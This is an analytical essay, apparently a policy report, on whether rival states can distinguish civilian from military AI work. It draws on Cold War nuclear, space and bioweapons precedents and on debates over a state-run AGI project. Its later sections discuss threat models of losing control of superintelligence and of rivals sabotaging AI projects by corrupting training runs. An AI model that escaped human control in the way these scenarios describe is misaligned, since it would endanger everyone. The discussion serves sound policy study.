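| Data centers | The model runs on separate, secured computers | Perhaps the building, but not the work inside |
| Refusals | The model refuses less with classified material | The announcement; outsiders cannot test it |
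| Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Probably small | Nothing |

The last row is an inference, because the announcement does not explain how Anthropic made the special versions. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which costs far less than the original training and preserves most of what the model has learned. If Anthropic did the same, the version used to plan operations is largely the same model that students use for help with their essays.

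Most of the changes that the table lists as visible can be seen because somebody chose to publish them. Beijing could read about Claude Gov because Anthropic publicized it, but a government that wanted to hide such a project could tell its supplier to keep it secret. A rival would then have to rely on spies, leaks and a few unusual job advertisements.

Inspecting the company would not help much either. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no "kill switch". The company had a motive to stress this, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and accused it of interfering in how the military uses its technology. If the statement is accurate, a Chinese inspector with full access to Anthropic's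 offices could not confirm how the military uses Claude.

A rival cannot identify a military program by its secrecy, because companies keep secrets too. Leading developers keep some models in-house that are stronger than the ones they sell, either because the models are unfinished or because they could be dangerous if misused. They also protect their model weights from competitors and thieves. A secure data center running a model that no outsider has seen could belong to a weapons program or to a company preparing its next product.

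Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, is more optimistic that civilian and military AI can be told apart. Max argues that companies build systems to be broadly useful, on product schedules and under pressure from regulators and customers, while states build them for robustness and control, under a chain of command and to meet the needs of missions. These differences are plausible for systems that a state designs from scratch, but Claude Gov combines a commercial model with secret users. Max also accepts that commercial advances can reach state programs through espionage, reverse engineering and researchers who change jobs, so a rival that saw a typical commercial laboratory would not know where its work ended up.

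### Does use reveal intentions better than ownership?

If a military can use a commercial model with little change, a rival might reasonably ignore who built the model and watch what the state does with it. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to agree on rules for behavior than on limits to capabilities. But they note that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

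This drawback is tolerable for some uses. A state that puts AI into armed drones has to build, test and station the drones, and its neighbors will probably notice before a war. But the uses that could contribute most to a decisive advantage, such as cyberattacks, military planning and weapons research, may leave no trace until they succeed. Hickey notes that a state might break into a foreign network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack. A government deciding whether to strike first needs a warning years earlier, while the other side is still building up its strength.

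Private ownership could provide some of that warning if it slowed the conversion to military use, since outsiders would have longer to notice. But the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that any delay would be short.

### Why the same technology alarms in some hands and not in others

The United States worries much less about Taiwan's long-standing dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress in the same field. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) uses this contrast to argue that how easily a rival can tell civilian from military technology depends on the country developing it as well as on the technology itself.

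The two features of the country that matter most are state-business relations and civil-military integration. State-business relations describe how far private companies have to serve the state's goals. If officials can appoint directors, withhold loans or invoke a security law, a foreign government will assume that those officials can also get a company's technology. Civil-military integration describes how far civilian and defense industry share technology, factories and people. It rises when the armed forces buy commercial inventions, and when defense organizations turn into commercial companies with old ties to the military. Huawei's founder, for example, came to Shenzhen with the Chinese army's engineering corps.

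Kot predicted that the United States would tighten export controls on China as either feature seemed more pronounced to Americans, and traced both sides of the relationship from the 1950s to 2025. Under Mao, the state ran the economy and gave priority to defense. After China entered the Korean War, the United States embargoed all trade with it, assuming that any gain would eventually help the Chinese military.

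After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, the United States stopped selling arms to China but wanted to keep selling it computers. It therefore set different rules for civilian and military buyers, which made it important to tell them apart. From 1996, American companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to Chinese civilians without a license, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule confirmed this distinction. In 2020, according to figures Kot cites, 97.9% of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China still went without a license.

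China's reforms made this approach look workable. Private business grew, and many state enterprises became corporations with managers and shareholders. Americans tended to overestimate the change. In 1998, when Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain that China was turning state enterprises into corporations, not privatizing them, former president George H. W. Bush reportedly replied that "we know what's going on". Kot argues that this wishful thinking helped keep controls loose and left Westerners unprepared when Xi Jinping tightened the party's hold on business.

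Xi tightened state control of companies through security laws that oblige them to assist the state, party cells inside private firms and golden shares in technology companies. He also made military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernization, a national strategy. The United States then expanded its export controls, at first company by company. The Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations, had 132 Chinese entries for military reasons in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. Military reasons accounted for 66% of the Chinese additions in that period. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including ordinary commercial products, to any buyer in China.

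Kot concludes that the evidence supports both predictions, though more strongly in some periods than others. The United States began lifting its embargo in 1971, when China's economy was still heavily militarized, because it wanted an ally against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s it sold China torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells. Kot acknowledges that the United States had no need to separate civilian from military buyers while it was deliberately helping both. Distinguishability seems to matter mainly between states that distrust each other but still want to trade.

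A harder problem is that hostility could explain the whole pattern, because a government that already fears China may both tighten controls and more readily see every Chinese company as an arm of the military. Some decisions also had other motives. Washington listed Huawei in 2019 mainly for breaking sanctions on Iran, and hoped to gain leverage in trade talks. Kot suggests comparing two periods of equal hostility in which China's companies differed in their independence, but doubts that such periods exist. The thesis also covers only one pair of countries, and only from the American side.

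By the same measures, the Pentagon's contracts and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic have made American AI harder to classify as civilian or military too. But Beijing may never have clearly distinguished American companies from their government. Kot notes that Marxism rejects the separation of economic and political power, and that Chinese planners studied the American defense industry as a model for military-civil fusion. If Chinese planners already see Silicon Valley as part of the American military effort, closer ties to the Pentagon will reduce their trust less than Washington might fear.

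## Did civilian control reassure rivals in the nuclear, space and biological fields?

During the Cold War, the United States put a civilian commission in charge of making its atomic bombs, presented its first satellites as scientific instruments and handed most of its main germ weapons laboratory to cancer researchers. Soviet officials had to decide how much of this to believe, while American officials had to judge a supposedly civilian Soviet organization that secretly developed biological weapons. Soviet archives are only partly open, so it is often easier to establish what Soviet officials could see than what they concluded.

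### Nuclear weapons under a civilian commission

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, intelligence confirmed the Western work and the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943. The letter's influence is hard to measure, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project. But Flyorov's reasoning was sound, and it didn't depend on whether civilians or the military ran the work. American physicists had begun to hold back fission papers in 1940, two years before the US Army took over.

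After the war, Congress transferred the bomb program from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the development of both military and peaceful nuclear technology. President Truman signed the law creating it, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1, 1946. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the first version of the bill reflected Manhattan Project scientists' desire for research and openness. Last-minute changes added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets.

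Civilians now built the bombs and at first kept custody of them, although the armed forces would drop them and the president would decide when. The civilian commission expanded production as the Cold War intensified, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*, and the American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953.

There is little evidence that civilian control of the American program mattered to Soviet leaders. In April 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill, the State Department asked its Moscow embassy how the Soviet Union was reacting to an American report, but that report was about international control of atomic energy. The Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, which grew out of the report. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* attributes the rejection to the balance of power, because the plan would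 have stopped the Soviet program while the United States kept a decisive lead. Seventeen days after Bernard Baruch presented the plan, the United States held its first postwar nuclear test. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 and kept it going after the civilian commission took over the American one. This suggests that he did not care who ran the American program, but a Soviet leader would probably have wanted the bomb in any case.

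The commission once resisted building a weapon. In late 1949, after the first Soviet test, its scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them within three months. The argument was secret, so it could hardly have reassured Moscow at the time, and it might not have done so even if it had been public. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in a memoir that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

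### Peaceful promises and inspections

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with the world, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Meanwhile the American arsenal kept growing, to more than 18,000 warheads by 1960. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in 1954 that spreading reactors would also spread the material for bombs. He was right, because reactors that run on uranium also produce plutonium.

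In May 1974 India carried out a nuclear test, which its government called a peaceful explosion. India's civilian atomic energy department had extracted the plutonium from the fuel of a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these supplies on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for international inspection. Pakistan, which had started its own weapons effort in 1972, did not accept that the test was peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries began to agree on stricter export rules.

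Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to confirm that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras in place between visits. If a plant's records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors find 92, the plant has to account for the missing eight kilograms, which is the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb.

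This system has reassured many governments, but only about what inspectors can check. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981 even though Iraq had joined the treaty and the agency was inspecting its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at the site they had been visiting for years. The agency then sought the right to inspect more than declared material. The safeguards were also never meant to reassure the United States and the Soviet Union about each other, because the treaty let both keep their nuclear weapons.

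Argentina and Brazil reassured each other by opening their nuclear plants to each other, even though their nuclear programs were not fully civilian. In the 1980s each had a uranium enrichment plant that international inspectors could not enter, and Brazil's navy ran the Brazilian one. The two presidents visited each other's plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 their governments set up a joint agency to inspect nuclear facilities in both countries. However, both countries had recently returned from military to elected government, and their rivalry was much milder than the Cold War.

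### Satellites for science and for spying

Eisenhower wanted photographs of the Soviet Union to guard against a surprise attack, but no law settled whether a satellite could fly over another country without permission. In 1955 a panel of scientific advisers recommended launching a small research satellite to establish "freedom of space" before the United States launched spy satellites. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for the military one.

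Eisenhower approved the satellite plan in May 1955 as NSC 5520, a policy paper attached to the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957). The Defense Department would build and launch the satellite, but officials would emphasize its peaceful purposes. They would try to launch it as part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program, provided that this did not delay American work, expose secret rocketry or imply that other countries had to consent. The satellite and much about its orbit would be public, but the means of launching it would stay classified. In July, the White House's *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955) announced the project as a contribution to science.

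The administration then chose Vanguard, a rocket based largely on research rockets, over an army design that used a military missile. This suited the scientific image, although a navy laboratory ran the project. In 1958 the defense official Donald Quarles reminded the National Security Council that the spy satellite program was older than the scientific one and needed the doctrine of free passage, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting*. By then the Soviet Union had helped to establish that doctrine, because Sputnik had flown over other countries without permission in October 1957 and their governments had not protested.

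NASA, the civilian space agency that Congress created in 1958, took over the scientific satellites and planetary probes. The Pentagon kept its own programs for observation, missile warning, communications and navigation. Some of the government's efforts to look peaceful only changed the wording. Hall recounts that a Pentagon agency told the Air Force to stop calling its spy satellite a "weapon system" because the name sounded aggressive. The government also limited the weapons themselves. Quarles ordered the Air Force to drop plans for satellites that carried nuclear weapons, over the objections of two generals, and the administration allowed only studies of offensive weapons in space. In 1959 a United Nations committee accepted that satellites on peaceful missions could pass over any country.

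CORONA, the first American program to photograph the Soviet Union from space, began flying that year under the name Discoverer. The Air Force ran Discoverer openly and described it as research into satellite technology and the recovery of capsules from orbit. A top-secret report of March 1959, which the Eisenhower Foundation summarizes, warned that technical experts might work out that Discoverer concealed a reconnaissance program.

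Soviet intelligence was suspicious within months. The KGB's *Report by Chairman of the Committee for State Security on American "Discoverer" Satellites* (1959) told ministers in September that the United States had launched six Discoverers and planned 15 more by the end of 1960. Washington had announced the radio frequencies and orbits of its other satellites but not of these, so its openness about scientific satellites made the secret ones easier to notice. In October, Communist Party officials considered a KGB request to track the satellites systematically, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Report by the Director of CC CPSU Department of Military Industry* (1959).

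The cover story may still have helped avoid a confrontation. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* predicted that Moscow would vigorously oppose any spying program that Washington openly admitted and defended. Soviet diplomats did campaign against spy satellites at the United Nations, but stopped in 1963, when the Soviet Union had its own. Moscow tolerated the American satellites largely because it wanted the same right of passage, and there is little sign that it ever believed they were scientific.

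### The Space Shuttle seen from Moscow

Soviet analysts were equally suspicious of a program that really was mainly civilian. In 1976 two mathematicians at a leading Soviet institute, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, concluded that NASA's planned Space Shuttle was primarily a weapon. They calculated that it could launch from California, dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and return after a single orbit.

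The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes some evidence the mathematicians had of military involvement. NASA and the Pentagon had two joint boards overseeing the shuttle, and the Air Force had asked for a vehicle that could glide far to either side of its path. The mathematicians also cited an American report to Congress, which they misread as calling the Pentagon the main future user rather than an important one. They dismissed the civilian flights as "good cover", although European companies were already building a laboratory to fit in the shuttle's cargo bay. They also overlooked that the bay's doors were on top of the vehicle and could not open during the dive.

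Soviet suspicion of the space shuttle seems to have started with the cost of launches. NASA justified the shuttle by saying that it would make launches cheaper, but Soviet researchers calculated that it would not, and looked for a hidden purpose. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* explains that their calculation was right, but that NASA had deceived itself about the savings. Another Soviet institute noted that the Americans planned to launch 1,770 tons a year, though they had never launched even 150, and suspected that they meant to test laser weapons in orbit.

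The Soviet government approved Buran, its own shuttle, on February 17, 1976, nine days before the first version of the two mathematicians' study appeared. The study therefore did not cause the decision, although some veterans of the program later claimed it did. The decree already listed countering the military use of space by "the likely adversary" among Buran's aims, so the fear predated the study. But the engineer in charge of Buran's airframe called the bombing theory "nonsense". It is still unknown what Soviet intelligence made of the American shuttle and how far it influenced the leadership.

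### A false civilian label and a true one

The United States gave up biological weapons at about the time the Soviet Union began a larger program behind a civilian front. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the military destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. Britain's draft had also included a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention.

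Biopreparat, a new organization that was officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work. It ran 40 to 50 facilities together with the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

From the outside, the Soviet facilities could just as easily have been making vaccines. Their civilian label did not convince American intelligence that the Soviet Union was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* found no reduction in offensive activity after the treaty took effect, and concluded that the Soviet Union was still producing biological agents. But the label helped hide the program's size, which became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, as Issues in Science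 and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes.

Soviet officials refused to believe that the American change was real. The health minister led a visit to the former weapons laboratories in August 1972, when their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that former Soviet weapons scientists all remembered being told in KGB briefings that the American program continued. Zilinskas infers that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet program, told colleagues that the Pentagon had moved the work to private companies and universities. No document confirms this, because the Soviet decisions remain secret. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found any such work at any site in the United States.

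The American government had given Moscow some reason for doubt. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the army fed false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, who continued to report a secret weapons program after Nixon had ended the real one. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. But his earlier book with Zilinskas suggests that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both could be true if the deception affected how much anthrax the Soviets made but not their decision to violate the treaty. The known party documents, which date from 1986 to 1992, do not mention the affair.

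In December 1991 a Soviet delegation of 13 inspected four American sites. One member was Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who had directed the concealment of its weapons work since 1988. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that the group insisted on seeing a round building that Soviet intelligence had identified as a test chamber, and found a pile of road salt inside. He was more impressed by the dust, the cracked insulation on the old tanks and a notebook from 1973 lying on the floor. One laboratory had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had two thousand. He concluded that the Americans had stopped their biological weapons work.

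The military members disagreed, and the official findings did not reflect what Alibek had seen. Before the trip, the head of Biopreparat had told a delegate to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons. Afterwards the two of them attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the visits had proved this, and sent it to the Kremlin. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials had always known the truth and had kept up the story to justify their own program. This is one defector's account, but it suggests that even a successful inspection may fail to reassure a government if the officials who report on it benefit from the threat.

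In the 1990s, American and European aid for converting the Soviet Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities gave foreigners access to them, which Leitenberg says provided assurance that the facilities were doing legitimate civilian work. Three defense ministry laboratories stayed closed, and in 2014 Leitenberg still could not tell whether they were developing weapons. Biopreparat had called itself civilian throughout, so access can explain why foreigners came to trust its former sites, but the label cannot. That access became possible only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

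### How far the comparison with AI holds

In these cases, "civilian control" usually meant control by one part of the government instead of another. The 1946 Act gave the US government ownership of all the bomb material in the country. Frontier AI, by contrast, belongs to companies with shareholders, foreign customers and employees who can resign and talk to journalists. A secret weapons program inside such a company would probably come to light sooner than the one at Biopreparat, which ran for some 17 years before its first defector. But private ownership also means a suspicious rival can imagine a hidden program in more places. If Smirnov did claim that the Pentagon had moved its germ weapons to companies and universities, no visit to a government laboratory could have disproved it.

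The fields also differ in what an outsider can measure and in how easily a civilian facility or product can serve the military.

| Technology | What a rival can measure | What military use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | A separate plant to extract plutonium from used fuel |
| Satellites | Launches, orbits and radio signals | A camera or other military payload |
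| Microbiology plants | Buildings and fermentation tanks | A different microbe in the same tanks |
| Frontier AI models | Data centers, chips and electricity | Often little more than a secure network and new instructions |

Nuclear safeguards work because a bomb needs kilograms of material that is hard to make and impossible to copy, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto ordinary disks. Inspectors could count every chip in a data center and still not know how many copies of the model existed. Biology is a closer comparison, because a few cells can grow into tons of a weapon. It is also discouraging, because the Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors of its own.

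The shuttle is the nearest precedent for a single product with many uses. Most of its flights were civilian, but Soviet analysts judged it by its most alarming customer. Chinese analysts could do the same with a model that serves millions of office workers and also the Pentagon. Like the Soviets, they might be puzzled by the spending, and suspect a hidden military purpose if they could not see how AI companies would earn it back. An engineer could have refuted the supposed plan to bomb Moscow by pointing to the shuttle's cargo doors, but a general-purpose model has no comparable feature that would rule out most military work.

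Secrecy is also a weaker warning sign in AI than it was for Flyorov or the KGB, who noticed missing information because Americans normally published it. AI companies already keep secrets, so a Chinese scientist reading the journals might see no change if the US government took over a company's project.

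## Would a nationalized or classified AGI program alarm rivals more than private companies do?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This was the top recommendation of 32 in its annual report, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. One of the report's chapters, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first to master them, will tip the balance of power in its favor. In an interview with Axios (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken called it critical for the United States to be the first mover.

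Despite the name, the commission did not ask the government to take over AI companies. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that the commission wanted to give them long-term contracts and funding, and to have the Pentagon make sure the project got priority. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out, still calls the plan a militarized race and says the evidence for it is thin. Congress is not known to have created the program.

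A government could therefore start a "Manhattan Project" for AI without owning a laboratory or classifying the work. Most critics have a more extreme version in mind, in which the state gathers the researchers and chips into one project of its own.

### Why a rival might sabotage a state program

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the best-known warning against the idea. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang picture the government using emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound full of top researchers, many of them inevitably Chinese citizens. They expect China to attack or sabotage such a project before it succeeds, for the following reasons:

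1. AI far better than people at nearly everything would threaten a rival's survival. If its builders controlled it, they could dominate the rival, and if they lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.
2. The rival would find out. Satellites can see the data centers, and one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
3. The rival could stop the work. It might begin by secretly corrupting the training process, then openly attack cooling systems or power plants with computer viruses, and fire missiles only if all that failed.
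4. The builders could not protect themselves. Putting a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a disloyal employee could still sabotage it.
5. A rival would therefore act before the project was finished, and governments that understood this would not start one.

They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

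None of the five steps depends on who owns the project. A company that lost control of its AI would endanger China as much as a government that did, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that powerful corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". The threat of sabotage applies to any attempt at domination. Civilian use might offer some protection, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to spare data centers that only serve consumers. They suggest inspections to distinguish these from dangerous projects, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building something dangerous. Without such inspections, a rival would have to guess what the chips are for.

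State funding might still add to the alarm, because a government that sets up a program to win an AGI race has announced that it wants to reach AGI before its rivals, whereas a company that builds a powerful model may only want customers.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman test the case for racing against its own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. It follows that a rival would have good reason to attack the project. They consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

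- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But the race would then have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

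Spying makes the problem worse. The project gives the United States no lead if China can steal the model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers, both inside the country that wins the race. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in AI ability, which is when people are most likely to lose control of the system. Even if they kept control, the few who ran the system could overpower their own country's institutions, and a coup would become much easier. The second danger also matters to a rival, because elections, courts and a free press give the rival some evidence of how the United States will behave, and a small secret group with superintelligence might no longer have to answer to any of them.

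A government may race even if it sees these dangers. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, but that waiting carries a 20% risk of China building it. It regards both outcomes as equally terrible, so it builds. If China could convincingly bring the 20% down to 5%, the same reasoning would lead the United States to wait.

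Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

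10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9

The state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will show restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be 50% confident. A state needs less reassurance the worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint.

However, this depends on the value of racing alone, which they set at just 2. A government that expected to dominate the world would set it much higher, such as the 50 in the earlier example of an aggressive state, and would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. The trust dilemma describes two frightened states well, but the rival doesn't know whether it faces a frightened state or an ambitious one.

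They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, since it would need the largest data centers. But companies build data centers of that size for commercial models, and a state program could rent space in one.

### Doubts about the attack and about the decisive moment

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr rejects threatening sabotage. He argues that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might strike because of a misunderstanding.

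Mazarr also doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries still have to be tested and new products manufactured, which gives rivals years to respond. Chinese experts seem to agree. According to Mazarr, most reports find that they see the competition as gradual, consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model, and do not believe that a profound strategic defeat is approaching.

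If he is right, a rival has less reason to fear any AI project, public or private. But a single state program would weaken two of his arguments. It could shrink hundreds of targets to a handful, and Katzke and Futerman note that extreme centralization makes a project more vulnerable to a single attack. Several competing companies with data centers across the country are harder to stop. A state program would also provide the clear starting point for a crisis that he says is missing, because a law taking over the AI companies would have a date and a public text.

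The objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to missile strikes. A rival could try to corrupt one training run without attacking the other sites, and might deny it. Mazarr accepts that perceptions could change if a profound threshold did emerge.

The two sides give opposite advice on secrecy. Mazarr recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, but also that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities so that no attack could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends more resilient AI infrastructure and ways to counter an adversary's AI weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes understandings not to fortify data centers, because even rumors of a protected project could cause a panic. A hidden, well-defended program is hard to attack,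 but a government that meant to dominate others would also build one.

Commercial developers can sound threatening too. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think statements like this give China and Russia clear reason to worry. Amodei ran a private company and had no military authority, but a Chinese official could reasonably take his statement as a sign of what American AI is for.

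### The case for a state program

A private company cannot make promises on its government's behalf. If Anthropic promises to keep its models out of weapons, the US government can turn to another supplier, as it did in 2026. A government that ran AGI development itself could sign an agreement with China, let inspectors into its laboratories and order its own engineers to stop. On this view, rivals are wrong to find private ownership reassuring, because the companies control neither the army nor one another.

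Competition makes it harder for companies to hold back. Bostrom (2025) acknowledges in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if one company declines to build a harmful product, another may fill the gap. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all five did so would be only 59%, whereas a single project would need only one decision to keep to it.

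Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known supporter of a state project. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development, because startups cannot protect such technology from spies or make decisions of such importance. He proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it offer China a deal. The United States would not interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology's spread. The weakness of this plan is that China would have to trust the promise just as it lost the power to enforce it, since Aschenbrenner expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it.

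A state project could be designed to make its restraint easier for rivals to believe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what such a project would need, without taking a position on whether to create one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of each new model. Development would stop at risk levels set in advance, and engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency halt. One division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for diplomacy, and another team would develop ways to verify international agreements, such as chips with built-in limits. The leaders would also plan how to use any decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

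A board and a pause rule would protect Americans whether or not China knew about them. They could reassure China only if it could see that they worked, and a project racing in secret would be unlikely to let China see that.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, was more skeptical in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It was unsure how centralization would affect the race with China, and opposed centralization mainly because it would concentrate too much power. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have since suggested an international project modeled on Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, whose member countries held shares and votes. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system.

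Governments can also make agreements about industries they don't own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, including American ones, because national laws require the owners to let them in. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Private companies were doing most of the AI work in both countries at the time.

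A state program's main advantage is that it could carry out an agreement faster and more completely. The government would know where every copy of a model was supposed to be and would not have to fight its own companies in court. But it could also order its engineers to build weapons, and no company could refuse. A state program would therefore reassure a rival more than private companies do if it came with an agreement and inspectors, but less if it did not.

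### Letting rivals buy shares

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on superintelligence, proposes to make private ownership more reassuring by opening it to foreigners. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments. A single country might own up to about 20%. The host government, presumably the United States, would still regulate the companies but would promise in laws and treaties not to seize them. Some data centers would be abroad, where other governments could take them if the United States broke that promise.

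Bostrom argues that a nationalized American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, and that rivals shut out of it would have more reason to race or to sabotage it. In a private company, shareholders would receive some of the profits and vote on what the company does. Rich and powerful people in China might invest personally, and would then have something to lose if the company failed.

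The United States would lose the foreign data centers if it took over a company, so having them abroad would signal that it does not intend to. But the loss would be small compared with a decisive advantage, and the government could copy the model weights before it lost the data centers.

Bostrom concedes that rivals would probably keep their own AI projects, since the United States could still restrict the sale of its best AI systems. He considered the situation in June 2025 a rough approximation of the model, because people around the world could already buy shares in Google's parent company and other firms. But American policy has not favored Chinese investors. The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project also proposed banning them from board seats in strategic technology industries, The Decoder reports.

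### State ownership, secrecy and military purpose

People who object to a Manhattan Project for AI often object to its state ownership, secrecy and military purpose all at once, but a project could have some of these features without the others.

| Example | Who does the work | Secret? | Military? | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | An organization of states | No | No | Nearly everything, because CERN publishes its results |
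| A company's unreleased AI model | A company | Yes | Not necessarily | Little until the release |
| The F-117 stealth aircraft before 1988 | A company | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear missiles under the START treaty of 1991 | The armed forces | Partly | Yes | The number of missiles and warheads, through inspections |
| The Manhattan Project | The army, with contractors | Yes | Yes | Only what spies and missing journal articles revealed |

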